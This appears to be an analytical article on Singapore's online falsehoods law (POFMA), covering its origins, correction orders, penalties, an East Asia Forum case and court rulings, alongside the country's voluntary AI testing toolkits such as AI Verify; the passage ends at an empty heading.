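# Singapore's online falsehoods law and AI testing toolkits as a model for governing AI

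## Background: Singapore, online falsehoods and AI

Singapore is a city-state of about six million people in Southeast Asia. Its government regulates online speech with binding orders but relies mostly on voluntary measures for artificial intelligence (AI). Under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), a minister can order the person who posted a statement online, or the platform that carries it, to publish a correction if the minister judges that the statement is false and that acting against it is in the public interest. Ignoring the order without a reasonable excuse is an offence. In 2022 the government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software kit that companies can choose to use to check their own AI systems against a set of principles.

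Singapore's rules are compulsory for speech but voluntary for AI products. This contrast is odd because the two programmes developed in the same years, under the same communications minister and partly within the same agency.

### A small state with a strong government

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, six years before independence, and has held a commanding majority in Parliament since the country became a republic, so a bill that the cabinet wants becomes law. Parliamentary debate rarely changes the result, but ministers set out their reasons there, and critics can hold them to those reasons later.

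The same governments have long required newspapers to hold a publishing permit and broadcasters to hold licences with conditions attached. *Second Reading Speech by Minister for Law, K Shanmugam* (Shanmugam, 2019) traced how this licensing system moved online. In 1996 the state brought internet content providers under a "class licence", which they hold automatically and which binds them to an official code of practice. In 2013 the regulator added individual licences for news sites that report regularly on Singapore. These sites had to post a S$50,000 bond and remove offending content within 24 hours of an order. The powers cover true statements and opinions as well as falsehoods, if the material offends against the public interest or national harmony.

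Ministers point to how seldom they have used these powers. Iswaran (2019), then communications minister, counted 39 take-down notices since 1996 in *Speech by Minister S Iswaran during the Second Reading for POFMA Bill*, and Shanmugam said that most take-downs concerned pornography, sexual solicitation, or religiously offensive or extremist material. The number is low, but it leaves out stories that editors decided not to run for fear of losing their licence, which is the harm critics of licensing usually have in mind. Before the falsehoods law passed, two alliances of civil society groups called the country an "already tightly controlled State" in a 2019 joint statement, CIVICUS's *Singapore*.

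The government's control over the domestic press does not extend to the companies through which Singaporeans now read and talk. Iswaran told Parliament that more than 96% of citizens under 50 regularly got news online, and that over half of residents used closed messaging services such as WhatsApp and WeChat. The large American platforms keep substantial offices in the city, which gives them and the government some leverage over each other. Iswaran argued that no minister would endanger jobs and investment by abusing the law, so the presence of the technology and media companies would act as "a natural check" on over-reach. This is a fair argument about how ministers will treat Google, but it offers much less reassurance to a local blogger, whose departure would not hurt the economy.

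For AI, Singapore depends on other countries even for hardware. In November 2026, as CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reported, the United States was introducing new restrictions and licensing requirements on sales of advanced computing chips to Singapore, and the digital minister, Josephine Teo, had to assure legitimate businesses that they would keep their access. At a summit panel in Jakarta, covered in AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026), she described AI sovereignty as the freedom to choose well among suppliers from any country, based on performance, cost, security and resilience.

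### What "small-state model" means

A country in this position cannot build or control the leading AI systems, but it can try to shape how people use them. Singapore does this by ordering platforms to act within its borders and by offering voluntary tests and standards to companies and other governments.

An order works when the company receiving it wants to keep doing business in Singapore and can comply easily, for instance by attaching a notice to a post that users there see. Standards are voluntary, so they work only if outsiders find them useful, and Singapore therefore puts a good deal of diplomatic effort into promoting them. As chair of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, it intends to bring the region's approaches to AI governance closer together, according to Goh's *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (2026). In October 2026 the foreign minister, Vivian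 Balakrishnan, called for a compact on common norms between governments, technology firms and the wider international community. His central demand was that small states have a say in shaping it, according to CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026).

Singapore's government did not design its online falsehoods law and its AI testing toolkits as a pair, and a country could copy either one without the other, so "model" is a loose description of them.

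### The bodies involved

A handful of ministries and agencies run both programmes.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Law | Drew up the falsehoods Bill and took it through Parliament in 2019 |
| Ministry of Digital Development and Information | Sets policy on media, online content and AI; its name until 2024 was the Ministry of Communications and Information |
| Ministry of Home Affairs | Oversees the police and internal security, including online crime and foreign interference |
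| Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | Regulates media and telecoms and also promotes the technology industry |
| POFMA Office | Gives effect to ministers' instructions under POFMA; the government set it up inside IMDA |
| AI Verify Foundation | Not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA that maintains the AI testing tools and accredits testing firms |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Part of the state's effort to evaluate advanced AI models |

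In its press releases, IMDA describes itself as a regulator that safeguards consumers "while fostering a pro-business environment". The same agency supervises broadcasters, houses the office that handles correction orders, and courts the technology companies that receive some of those orders.

### How the falsehoods law came about

On 5 January 2018 the law and communications ministries published a Green Paper, a document that sets out a problem for discussion, on deliberate online falsehoods. Five days later Parliament took up a motion to appoint a select committee on the subject. Parliament of Singapore's *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* lists ten members, including Shanmugam, who would later bring the Bill, and Pritam Singh of the opposition Workers' Party. The committee sat on eight days in March 2018 and heard from Facebook, Google and Twitter, local editors, academics,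 human rights campaigners, and researchers from Ukraine and Latvia who had studied Russian information campaigns. It heard some of the evidence on national security in private.

The committee reported on 19 September 2018 with 22 unanimous recommendations. Parliament of Singapore's *Report of the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* argues that falsehoods travel further and faster than facts, citing a 2018 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found Twitter users were 70% more likely to repost false stories than true ones. It adds that corrections tend to reach a different audience from the one that saw the falsehood. The committee considered Singapore an attractive target because it is militarily strong for its region and socially diverse, and noted that foreign states had already run information operations against it. It also concluded that the government could not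 rely on the platforms to act by themselves, since Facebook, Twitter and Google had confirmed that they generally would not remove content merely for being false unless a law required it. In the committee's view, schools, good journalism and fact-checkers would all help, but the government also needed legal powers that could stop a falsehood within hours.

Parts of this are better supported than others. The company statements are on the record. The claim that foreign states had targeted Singapore rests partly on closed sessions, so outsiders have to take it on trust. Most of the report's detailed cases come from abroad: the 2016 American election, the Brexit referendum and Ukraine. The committee conceded that the evidence on whether falsehoods change votes was still unclear.

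It also looked briefly at fabricated media. It described deepfakes, realistic fake video or audio of real people doing or saying things they never did, as already cheap and fairly easy to make. In its most striking example, which involved no AI, a simple cut in a recording of a speech by a former governor of Jakarta made him seem to commit blasphemy, and huge protests followed.

The government accepted the report in principle on 20 September 2018, the day after it appeared, and tabled the Bill on 1 April 2019. The Ministry of Law's *New Bill to Protect Society from Online Falsehoods and Malicious Actors* (2019) presented corrections as the main remedy and said that the Bill would not apply to opinion, criticism, satire or parody. The false post would usually stay up with the facts beside it, and a platform might also have to show the correction to people who had already seen the post. This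 was meant to address the committee's worry that corrections may not reach people who saw the falsehood.

Shanmugam opened the main debate on 7 May with a broader problem, the collapse of public trust in Western institutions. By his own figures, Singapore had not suffered this collapse. In the 2019 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, trust in government was 67 points in Singapore, against an average of 47 across 26 countries. He argued for prevention because the same forces, including falsehoods spread through social media, would reach Singapore sooner or later.

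His other main argument was that the Bill narrowed the state's powers. The Broadcasting Act already let the government order the removal of true statements and opinions, with no direct appeal to a court, whereas the new law would cover only false statements of fact and would allow an appeal to the High Court. He was right about the kinds of speech covered, but the older Act remained available alongside POFMA. Shanmugam also acknowledged that the new law could reach internet companies based outside Singapore, which the older Act could not do without amendment.

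Iswaran's remarks the next day help explain why that mattered. He said IMDA had found its existing powers "blunt tools", because using them against one falsehood on a platform would mean blocking the whole platform. He also rejected the German approach, which requires companies to police content under threat of heavy penalties. He thought these companies would remove too much, and that a government should not leave decisions about the national interest to private firms. Instead, ministers would decide and tell platforms exactly what to do.

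Opponents focused on who should decide. Singh (2019), in *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill*, urged Parliament to rely on judges rather than the executive. Singh had joined in the unanimous report, so the dispute by then was less about whether to legislate than about who should hold the power. Ong (2019), in *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Education*, told the House that 124 academics had signed a letter of concern by the afternoon of 6 May.

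Parliament passed the Bill on 8 May 2019, 37 days after its introduction. The government published the Act in its official gazette on 25 June (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill passed in Singapore Parliament*, 2019), and the Act took effect on 2 October.

### How the AI programme came about

The AI programme started at almost the same time and drew far less attention. In June 2018, between the committee's hearings and its report, IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, published a discussion paper on the ethics of AI. On 23 January 2019 Iswaran released the Model AI Governance Framework, a guide for companies that use AI, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) gave it two guiding principles: decisions that involve AI should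 be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be "human-centric". IMDA asked companies to try the guide and send comments. It had a foreign audience in mind from the start, and promised a way of measuring compliance that regulators and certification bodies around the world could "adopt and adapt".

A second edition followed in January 2020, together with a self-assessment guide. IMDA announced AI Verify, a testing toolkit that companies could run themselves, on 25 May 2022, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot* (2022). Teo presented it at Davos as a pilot version. By then, ten organisations had tested it or commented on it, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and DBS Bank. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI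 testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) states that the toolkit sets no ethical standards of its own and that a system that has gone through the tests may still be biased or unsafe. Developers use the toolkit to check their own claims about a system.

On 7 June 2023 Teo launched the AI Verify Foundation to develop the tools in the open with outside programmers. The foundation, which IMDA wholly owns, lists its seven initial premier members as IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek.

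By that date the technology had changed. The 2019 framework was designed for systems that score, sort or recommend, such as software that helps a bank judge a loan application. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or video on request. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is trained on huge quantities of text, writes answers to whatever a user types, and powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies have since used these models to build AI agents, which take actions, such as sending messages or operating other software, with little human supervision. IMDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI on the day the foundation opened, and editions of the Model Framework for generative and agentic AI came later. All editions of the framework are voluntary.

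### Why one side is compulsory

Ministers have usually defended the falsehoods law and the AI testing toolkits in separate speeches. On falsehoods, they argue that the state must act quickly because a rumour can do its damage within hours. The government says it is selective even so. *S'pore takes targeted approach to online regulation* (Tan, 2026) reports that Sim Ann, a senior minister of state for home affairs, told a forum in June 2026 that regulating everything online was not feasible and that the state concentrates on matters of national and public interest. On AI, ministers argue that nobody yet knows well enough what a good test looks like. Singapore's ambition to be a hub for the AI industry also favours this approach, and cynics would consider it the main reason.

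The select committee's reasoning is hard to reconcile with this division. In 2018 it rejected leaving falsehoods to voluntary action by technology companies, partly because it saw "a fundamental conflict of interest" between their business and the public good. A company that tests its own AI product has a similar conflict. Treating the two differently may be defensible, because a false post about a bank run is an identifiable act with an identifiable harm, while the faults of an AI system are often diffuse and hard to measure. That is a reason to move slowly on AI, but it does not make self-testing more trustworthy in the meantime.

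The government has begun to say that the voluntary stage will not last. In September 2026 Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where passengers rely on hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations that they never see, and said that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". She added that the safeguards still need more research and testing, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). Three months earlier she had described a plan for "nutrition labels" that would state an AI application's purpose and limits. The labels will probably also start as voluntary, and the government will decide on further steps after seeing whether they work.

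## How a correction order works

Any minister can start a correction order without prior court approval. Section 10 of the *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) sets two conditions. Someone must have communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore, and the minister must be "of the opinion" that an order is in the public interest. If the recipient appeals, a court can examine the first condition, but it cannot cancel the order on the ground that it disagrees with the minister about the second.

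The minister then instructs the POFMA Office, which must carry out the instruction and so does not act as a second check. The office sends the order to the recipient, who must post a notice by a set deadline. The government publishes its own account of the facts on Factually, its fact-checking website, and the notice usually links there.

### What counts as a false statement of fact

Under the Act, a "statement" can be words, numbers, still or moving images, sounds or symbols. It is a statement of fact if it conveys something that a reasonable person who saw or heard it "would consider to be a representation of fact", whatever the author intended. The Ministry of Law promised in 2019 that the law would not touch opinion, criticism, satire or parody, but the Act has no separate exemption for them. They fall outside the Act only when a reasonable person would not take them as factual. This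 test is easy to apply to a cartoon but much harder to apply to a sentence like "the police acted for the minister's private benefit", which some people read as a judgement and others as an allegation.

The law defines "false" more broadly than everyday usage does, covering anything "false or misleading", in whole or in part, whether by itself or because of its context. A single wrong detail in a long article is enough, and a literally accurate sentence can still qualify if it leaves out something that changes its meaning. There is a good reason for this breadth, since a law that covered only invented words might have missed the edited Jakarta speech. But whether an omission makes a statement misleading is often arguable, and a minister makes the initial decision.

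A statement counts as communicated in Singapore once one user there can access it over the internet. This includes statements on foreign websites with no office in the country and on closed messaging services, so in principle a WhatsApp message to one person qualifies. The POFMA Office can send an order to someone abroad and require them to act there. It can do so even if the author has already edited or deleted the statement, or had no reason to think it was false. The definition of a statement covers generated images and sound as well as real ones, but it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot's answers.

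### What counts as the public interest

Acting is in the public interest if it is "necessary or expedient" for any of these purposes:

- the security of Singapore
- public health, public finances, public safety or public tranquillity
- friendly relations with other countries
- preventing influence on the outcome of a presidential, general or by-election or a referendum
- preventing incitement of enmity, hatred or ill-will between groups
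- preventing a fall in public confidence in how the government, an organ of state or a statutory board does its work

The list is not exhaustive, so a minister can rely on other reasons. "Expedient" is also a much lower standard than "necessary". An order only has to be useful for the purpose, and the minister need not show that a press statement or a reply in Parliament would have failed.

The last purpose matters most for political speech. Almost any false accusation against a ministry could lower confidence in it, and the minister who decides that the accusation is false may be the one in charge of that ministry. This purpose also follows closely from Shanmugam's case for protecting public trust, so anyone who accepts that case will find it hard to leave out. But people who worry about ministers judging their own critics will struggle to accept it.

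### What the notice involves

A correction direction requires the recipient to publish, at their own expense, a notice that declares the statement false, gives the official facts or a link to them, or does both. The minister sets the notice's wording, location and deadline. The order can require a notice beside every copy the recipient has put online and beside any "substantially similar" statement. It can also require a notice in print. In March 2026, the publisher Terry Xu and a company had to put notices in *The Straits Times* as well as on websites, Facebook and Instagram, according to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation* (2026).

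The original text can stay up unedited, and the recipient can dispute the correction as long as the notice appears as ordered. When Bloomberg received a correction direction, it published the notice and added that it "respectfully disagrees" and stood by its reporting (Malaysia and Singapore Society of Australia, 2025).

A recipient who wants the order withdrawn must first ask the same minister to vary or cancel it, and can go to the High Court only if the minister refuses. In the meantime the order stays in force. A contract or rule of professional conduct that forbids compliance is no defence, but the Act protects anyone who complies in good faith from being sued for it.

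The notice is short and links to a page that makes the government's argument. Besides the facts, these pages can give readers the government's description of its own character. In a 2023 case, Factually (2023) set out the details of a corruption investigation, then added that the prime minister had made the government's stance "very clear" and that it would act whatever "the embarrassment or political cost".

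### The other powers, from mildest to strongest

The correction direction is the mildest of eight measures. The first three add information to what people see, and the rest restrict it.

| Measure | Who receives it | What that party must do |
|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The person who made the statement | Post a notice; the original may stay up |
| Targeted correction direction | The platform that carried the statement | Show a notice to users in Singapore who open the material |
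| General correction direction | Platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecoms companies on a government list | Carry a notice to all their users or readers in Singapore, or to a specified group of users |
| Stop communication direction | The person who made the statement | Make it unavailable in Singapore, deleting it if necessary |
| Disabling direction under POFMA | The platform that carried the statement | Block the material for users in Singapore |
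| Account restriction direction | A platform on the government list | Stop a fake or automated account from posting to, or interacting with, users in Singapore |
| Declared online location | The owner or operator of a site or account | Display a warning and earn no money from operating it |
| Access blocking order | Internet providers | Block a site for users in Singapore |

Some of these orders carry extra duties for the large platforms on the government's list. A targeted correction direction can require them to attach the notice to identical copies of the material and send it to users they know saw the material before the order arrived. Platform notices must also be conspicuous, appear near the false statement and be understandable without clicking a link. If a platform makes the notice hard to see, the minister can order specific improvements, and the platform commits an offence only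 if it ignores that order.

A general correction direction can require companies to publish a correction even if they had nothing to do with the falsehood, so the Act lets them sue the author for their costs. They win only if the court finds it more likely than not that the author committed the separate crime of spreading a harmful falsehood.

Account restriction is the only order here that does not always require a falsehood. The minister must first decide that an account is automated or that its holder is posing as someone else, considering the account's age, any suspicious pattern of activity and whether its details match the country it claims to come from. Coordinated activity across two or more accounts that aims to mislead users on any matter is then enough to justify a restriction, which can be indefinite.

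The government can make a site or account a "declared online location" when it has carried at least three different statements that are under POFMA orders and first appeared there within the previous six months. A declaration lasts up to two years and also covers mirror copies of the site. To cut off funding, it bars the operator from accepting advertising or subscription money, requires advertising firms to take reasonable steps to keep paid content off the site, and prohibits anyone from knowingly funding the site's falsehoods. If the operator leaves out a required warning or paid content still appears, the minister can have platforms or internet providers block access to the site.

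Access blocking mostly serves to enforce the other measures. It is available when an author or a platform disobeys an order, or when a platform refuses an instruction to appoint someone in Singapore to receive orders. In the second case, the block can cover the platform's whole service.

By July 2026, ministers had issued none of the directions in the middle of this range (stop communication, disabling and account restriction), according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). Someone who refuses to post a notice therefore does not normally face an order to delete the statement. Instead, the next steps have been a notice placed by the platforms and, in a few cases, a block on the whole site.

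### Penalties

It is an offence to ignore a correction order without a reasonable excuse, but making a false statement and then correcting it when told to is not an offence by itself. In October 2026 the activist Kokila Annamalai, who had answered a correction order with an article titled "I Defy", contested a charge of defying it in the first such trial (CNA, *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order*, 2026).

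The Act also creates crimes that need no prior order. The main one, in section 7, applies to a person who spreads a false statement of fact while "knowing or having reason to believe" that it is false and that it is likely to cause harm. The harms match the six public-interest purposes fairly closely, and include diminished confidence in government bodies. "Reason to believe" means that prosecutors do not have to prove actual knowledge, only that the person had grounds to believe these things. The crime covers statements sent by text message as well as over the internet, but it does not apply to platforms and telecoms companies that merely carry them.

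The maximum penalties are as follows. For individuals the court can impose the fine, the prison term or both.

| Offence | Individuals | Companies and others |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a correction or stop communication direction | S$20,000, 12 months | S$500,000 |
| Ignoring an order addressed to platforms or media companies | S$20,000, 12 months | S$1 million |
| Earning money from a declared online location, or leaving out its warning | S$40,000, 3 years | S$500,000 |
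| Spreading a harmful falsehood (section 7) | S$50,000, 5 years | S$500,000 |
| The same, using a bot or fake account to speed up its spread | S$100,000, 10 years | S$1 million |
| Making a bot to spread falsehoods, or taking payment for a service used to spread them | S$30,000, 3 years | S$500,000 |

The penalties in the last row double if the falsehood is likely to cause one of the listed harms. A platform that keeps defying an order after conviction can be fined up to a further S$100,000 a day. An internet provider that fails to carry out a blocking order can be fined up to S$20,000 a day, to a maximum of S$500,000.

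The Act defines a bot as any program that runs automated tasks, which covers a great deal of ordinary software. Making one is a crime only if the maker intends it to spread falsehoods.

### Who decides during an election

Ministers lose these powers during a general election, from the day the writ of election is issued until the polls close. A public officer, whom the Act calls the "alternate authority", uses them instead. Each minister must appoint an officer before the period starts, and the government must announce the appointment in its official gazette.

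During a general election, ministers' powers to issue orders pass automatically to substitutes, which keeps candidates from issuing orders against their opponents. Each substitute is still a government official chosen by the minister, though. For by-elections and presidential elections, ministers can choose whether to hand over their powers.

### An example: East Asia Forum, January 2025

East Asia Forum is an Australian academic website that publishes short articles on politics and economics in Asia. On 14 January 2025 it published "Singapore's new prime minister entangled in old politics" by Michael Barr, an associate professor at Flinders University. Eight days later Indranee Rajah, a minister in the Prime Minister's Office, instructed the POFMA Office to take action over the article.

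The POFMA Office's *Issuance of Correction Direction under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation* (2025) required the site to post notices on the article and on its social media posts sharing it. The notices had to say that the article contained false statements of fact and link to the government's clarification. The POFMA Office gave the usual justification, that readers could compare both versions and draw their own conclusions, but did not name a public-interest ground. The Prime Minister's Office came close to naming one when it said the government had to safeguard "hard-won public trust."

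Raguraman (2025), in *East Asia Forum issued Pofma order over multiple false statements*, listed four statements that the government called false. They are worth comparing with what Barr wrote in *Singapore’s New Prime Minister Entangled In Old Politics*.

Barr's clearest error was to refer to a "complete absence of any laws or conventions" requiring politicians in office to declare their interests and assets. The government replied that the 2005 Code of Conduct for Ministers requires such declarations. A correction notice suits this sort of claim well because anyone can look up the code.

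A second statement concerned executives of a government-linked company who had paid US$55 million in bribes. Barr wrote that they "were not charged or publicly identified due to 'lack of evidence'". The government answered that Singapore's anti-corruption bureau had given six of them stern warnings, and that prosecutors had weighed several considerations, including "evidentiary difficulties". The executives had indeed escaped charges in Singapore, partly because of problems with evidence, but Barr left out the warnings and the other considerations. The government's case therefore depends on the words "misleading" and "in part" in the definition.

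The third was about a family dispute over the house of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. Barr wrote that the state had used the cabinet, Parliament, the police and two planning and building agencies to advance former prime minister Lee Hsien Loong's wish to turn his father's house into a memorial. The government said that Lee Hsien Loong had long since recused himself from decisions on the house, that nobody had yet decided its future, and that the police were investigating his brother because a disciplinary tribunal had found that the brother and his wife lied under oath. People can check each of these points. They count against Barr's underlying allegation, which is about motive, but don't settle it.

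The government's reading was weakest on the fourth statement. The government said the article alleged that prosecutors had charged Pritam Singh, the Workers' Party leader, without basis. Barr had only included "prosecuting the Leader of the Opposition" in a list of things the government had spent its time and resources on. The list is plainly hostile, and it goes on to mention "cleaning up the ruling elite's dirty laundry", but at most it implies that the charges were baseless. The government refuted that implication by pointing out that the court had called on Singh to enter his defence, which showed that there were grounds to prosecute.

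The order went out at 10am on 22 January and gave the site until 4pm to comply, according to a timeline from the digital ministry (MDDI, 2025). The POFMA Office sent reminders at 4pm and 10pm. At 2pm the next day the site replied that it was dealing with the matter "as quickly as possible" in consultation with its university. Two hours later it added an editorial response at the bottom of the article, disagreeing with the government. The POFMA Office sent a third reminder and gave the site until 4pm on 24 January to apply for more time, but the site did not reply.

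At 7pm on 24 January, 57 hours after the first order, Indranee had the POFMA Office send targeted correction directions to Meta, LinkedIn and X, requiring them to show notices to users in Singapore who had seen or would see the site's posts. At the same time, the digital minister directed IMDA to order internet providers to block the site.

The site's view of the order became public partly through a February report by the Malaysia and Singapore Society of Australia. The site held that three of the four claims attributed words to Barr that he had not written. On the fourth, it added the word "publicly" to the passage on declaring interests, which narrowed the claim to one about public declarations. By the time of the report, it had also added a link to the correction notice beside the article. Compared with Barr's text, the site's objection is strong on the claim about Singh and fairly weak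 on the other two, where the government's paraphrase is close to what he wrote.

The site had already been in a dispute over where to place a correction notice. In September 2023 it received a correction direction over a different article and put the government's response in the comment section below it. The government blocked the site because the notices had to appear at the top of the article and on the main page (POFMA Office, 2023). A correction direction formally leaves the article in place for readers to judge, but the site took the article down and asked the government to cancel the direction. The digital ministry, then known as MCI, lifted the block after six days (MCI, 2023).

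The ministry's 2025 order also blocked the whole East Asia Forum website, including pages that had nothing to do with Barr or Singapore, although the Act allows a block on a single web page. POFMA gave ministers finer tools than the ones Iswaran had called blunt, but they can still block a whole site at the end of the process. The ministry promised to cancel the block if the site complied in full. The government lifted one access blocking order in June 2026, but the POFMA Office's published figures do not identify the site.

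## Who decides what is false: ministers and courts

A minister's finding that a statement is false takes effect before any judge reviews it. A person ordered to publish a correction notice can challenge the order in court, but must publish the notice while the case is pending.

### From the minister to the High Court

The recipient has to ask the minister to vary or cancel the order before appealing to the High Court. Rules that accompanied the Act in 2019 set a short timetable: the minister has two working days to reply, the recipient then has 14 days to file an appeal, and the court should hear it within six working days. Individuals pay no hearing fee for the first three days, and ministers said at the time that court fees could be as low as S$200. Lawyers cost extra, and few people could have argued the early appeals without one, since they involved labour statistics and constitutional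 law.

The first two appeals moved at this pace. The Singapore Democratic Party (SDP), an opposition party, asked for cancellation on Friday 3 January 2020. The minister refused on Monday 6 January, the party filed its case on 8 January, and the hearing began on 16 January. The Online Citizen, a news website run by Terry Xu, asked for cancellation on 22 January, the day of its order. It received a refusal on 24 January and a judgment on 19 February.

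The High Court can set an order aside on only three grounds:

- the recipient did not communicate the statement in Singapore
- the statement is not a statement of fact, or is true
- it is not technically possible to comply

The first ground also covers cases in which the minister misread the article. If the article does not contain the statement that the minister attributes to it, its publisher did not communicate that statement, and the court can set the order aside.

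None of the grounds of appeal covers the public interest, so a person cannot appeal on the basis that their mistake was small and harmless. Ordinary judicial review is still open in principle, but the judge asks only whether an official acted lawfully, rationally and by a fair process, and does not remake the decision. Since the Act lets a minister act whenever an order is "expedient" for an open-ended list of purposes, a recipient would struggle to show that the minister had exceeded the powers it grants.

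A recipient can also argue that the Act itself is unconstitutional. The Attorney-General, who represents the government in these cases, argued that an appeal against an order was the wrong place to do this. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021), reasoning that an order made under an unconstitutional law would be void.

### Two High Court judges disagree

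The SDP case began in June 2019, when the party published an article on its population policy that referred to "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched". PMETs are professionals, managers, executives and technicians, and "retrenched" means laid off. The party linked to the article in two Facebook posts, on 30 November and 2 December. The second post included a drawing with a falling line for "local PMET employment" and a rising line for foreign PMETs. On 14 December the manpower minister issued three correction directions, one for each publication, and the party complied by the deadline of 4pm the next day.

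The party's sentence about a rising proportion can mean two things. It can mean that PMETs made up a growing share of laid-off workers, which was true according to a *Straits Times* headline that the party relied on. It can also mean that a growing share of PMETs were losing their jobs, but that share fell between 2015 and 2018, according to ministry figures that the party did not dispute. Justice Ang Cheng Hock rejected the first reading, which the party argued for, because the party's article did not specify what the proportion was of. He also rejected the government's main reading, that the absolute number of layoffs had been rising, because it ignored the word "proportion". He accepted the government's fallback reading, that a growing share of local PMETs were losing their jobs, found that statement false and upheld the orders.

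So the government won even though it got the meaning wrong at first. That is reasonable if the aim is to correct what readers probably understood from the article, but it is harder on the party, which had to publish a correction of one statement and then defend itself in court against a slightly different one.

The judge held that the minister must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the statement is false. He reasoned that the constitution starts from freedom of speech, so anyone restricting it must justify doing so. The court rules described the appeal as a rehearing, which he took to mean that the minister's view had no weight as evidence. He also pointed to a "clear information asymmetry", since a ministry has data and staff that the person who made the statement often lacks.

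Two weeks later Justice Belinda Ang Saw Ean reached the opposite conclusion in the Online Citizen case. In January 2020 a Malaysian group, Lawyers for Liberty, had alleged, citing an unnamed officer, that prison officers in Singapore were told to kick a prisoner's neck if the rope broke during a hanging. The Online Citizen reported the allegation the same day under a headline that attributed it to the group, and wrote that it had asked the home affairs ministry for comment. Six days later the home affairs minister ordered The Online Citizen to post a notice that the article contained false statements of fact made by Lawyers for Liberty.

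Belinda Ang thought that the appellant bore the burden of proof because the Act lists what an appellant has to establish. She did not think that a correction direction restricted free speech, because the original text stays up and the constitution protects information rather than misinformation. She noted that Parliament had not raised the problem of unequal access to information, and thought a court could reduce it anyway by requiring the government to respond once the appellant produced some credible evidence that the statement was true.

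The burden of proof made no difference to The Online Citizen, which took no position on whether the allegation was true. It argued that it had accurately reported that somebody made the allegation. The judge rejected this argument because, in her view, every statement under the Act is either fact or opinion, and a report of someone else's factual claim is still a statement of fact. The Act also allows an order against a person who had no reason to think the statement was false. A deputy director of the prison service swore that the service had never used the alleged procedure, and the judge saw no reason to doubt him.

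That part of the ruling has large consequences for journalism because newspapers regularly report serious allegations before anyone can verify them, naming the source and inviting the other side to reply. Under this reading, a careful report of that kind can receive the same order as the press release behind it. Ministers can fairly answer that the repeated allegation does as much damage as the original, and that a notice giving the official denial is close to what a good editor would print. But the notice goes further than a printed denial, because the publisher must declare the allegation false rather than report that the ministry denies it.

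### What the Court of Appeal decided

Both then appealed to the Court of Appeal, which heard the two appeals together in September 2020. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for five judges, gave judgment on 8 October 2021.

The government won the case, but the judges rejected one of its arguments about free speech. The Attorney-General had argued that false speech has no constitutional protection, and that a false statement is false even before a court has ruled on it. The judges called this untenable, since it would make a statement false because a minister had said so. "The Minister may, after all, be mistaken," they wrote. A statement that a minister has identified as false therefore keeps its constitutional protection at least until a court finds it false, and the government has to be able to justify restricting it.

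The judges then applied a test from an earlier case about the limits of free speech. They had to consider whether the law restricts the right, whether Parliament considered the restriction necessary or expedient for a purpose the constitution allows, and whether the law is objectively linked to such a purpose. Those purposes include security, friendly relations with other countries and public order. The SDP argued that two of the Act's own purposes, protecting elections from influence and protecting public confidence in government, went well beyond public order. The Online Citizen wanted the court to strike out the words that let a minister act on a statement that is false only "in part", or at least to require orders to be proportionate. The court upheld the Act as it stood.

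This outcome is due in large part to the test the court applied. Article 14 of the constitution lets Parliament restrict speech as it "considers necessary or expedient", and a court that looks for a link between a law and a permitted purpose will usually find one. Courts in many other democracies would also ask whether a milder measure would have worked. A government copying the Act could not assume that its own judges would reach the same result.

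The court agreed with Belinda Ang that the person challenging an order bears the burden of proving that it should be set aside. This matters most when the government holds the facts, as it does with executions or cabinet discussions, and it takes away much of what Ang Cheng Hock had offered appellants.

The court also gave judges a sequence to follow. They first establish what statement the minister has identified and what the minister meant by it. They then ask whether the article or post, read objectively, contains that statement. Neither the author's intentions nor the minister's control this reading, and an appellant has the best chance at this step. Finally, judges consider whether the statement is one of fact, whether it is false, and whether the recipient communicated it in Singapore.

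The SDP argued that "local" in its December drawing meant Singapore citizens. The ministry's figures combined citizens with permanent residents, who are foreigners with a long-term right to live in the country, so they could not show that a claim about citizens alone was false. Ang Cheng Hock rejected this argument because official statistics use "local" for both groups, but the party won this point on appeal. The court set aside the first half of the third correction direction, which concerned local PMET employment, according to *Court of Appeal’s Judgment on POFMA* by the party's lawyers, Eugene Thuraisingam LLP. The rest of the third direction and the other two directions survived.

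The Online Citizen lost its appeal outright. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs stressed in its *MHA Statement on Court of Appeal’s Dismissal of the Online Citizen’s Appeal* (2021) that the site had not tried to prove the allegations about executions. In June 2020 the site had asked to submit supporting affidavits from a Malaysian lawyer who said he had received the information from a former prison officer, but by the hearing its counsel accepted that the truth of the allegations was no longer the focus of the appeal.

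Later cases have followed the 2021 framework, and appellants have had little success. In 2022 the High Court dismissed another SDP challenge, to a correction direction issued on 4 July 2020 during the general election campaign. According to a digest by Legal Wires, the court also considered another appeal by The Online Citizen that year and had to address whether the dispute was moot, as well as the usual questions of meaning, fact and falsity. The SDP's earlier success against half of one direction appears to be the only time a court has cancelled any part of a correction direction.

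### When a minister rules on criticism of the minister

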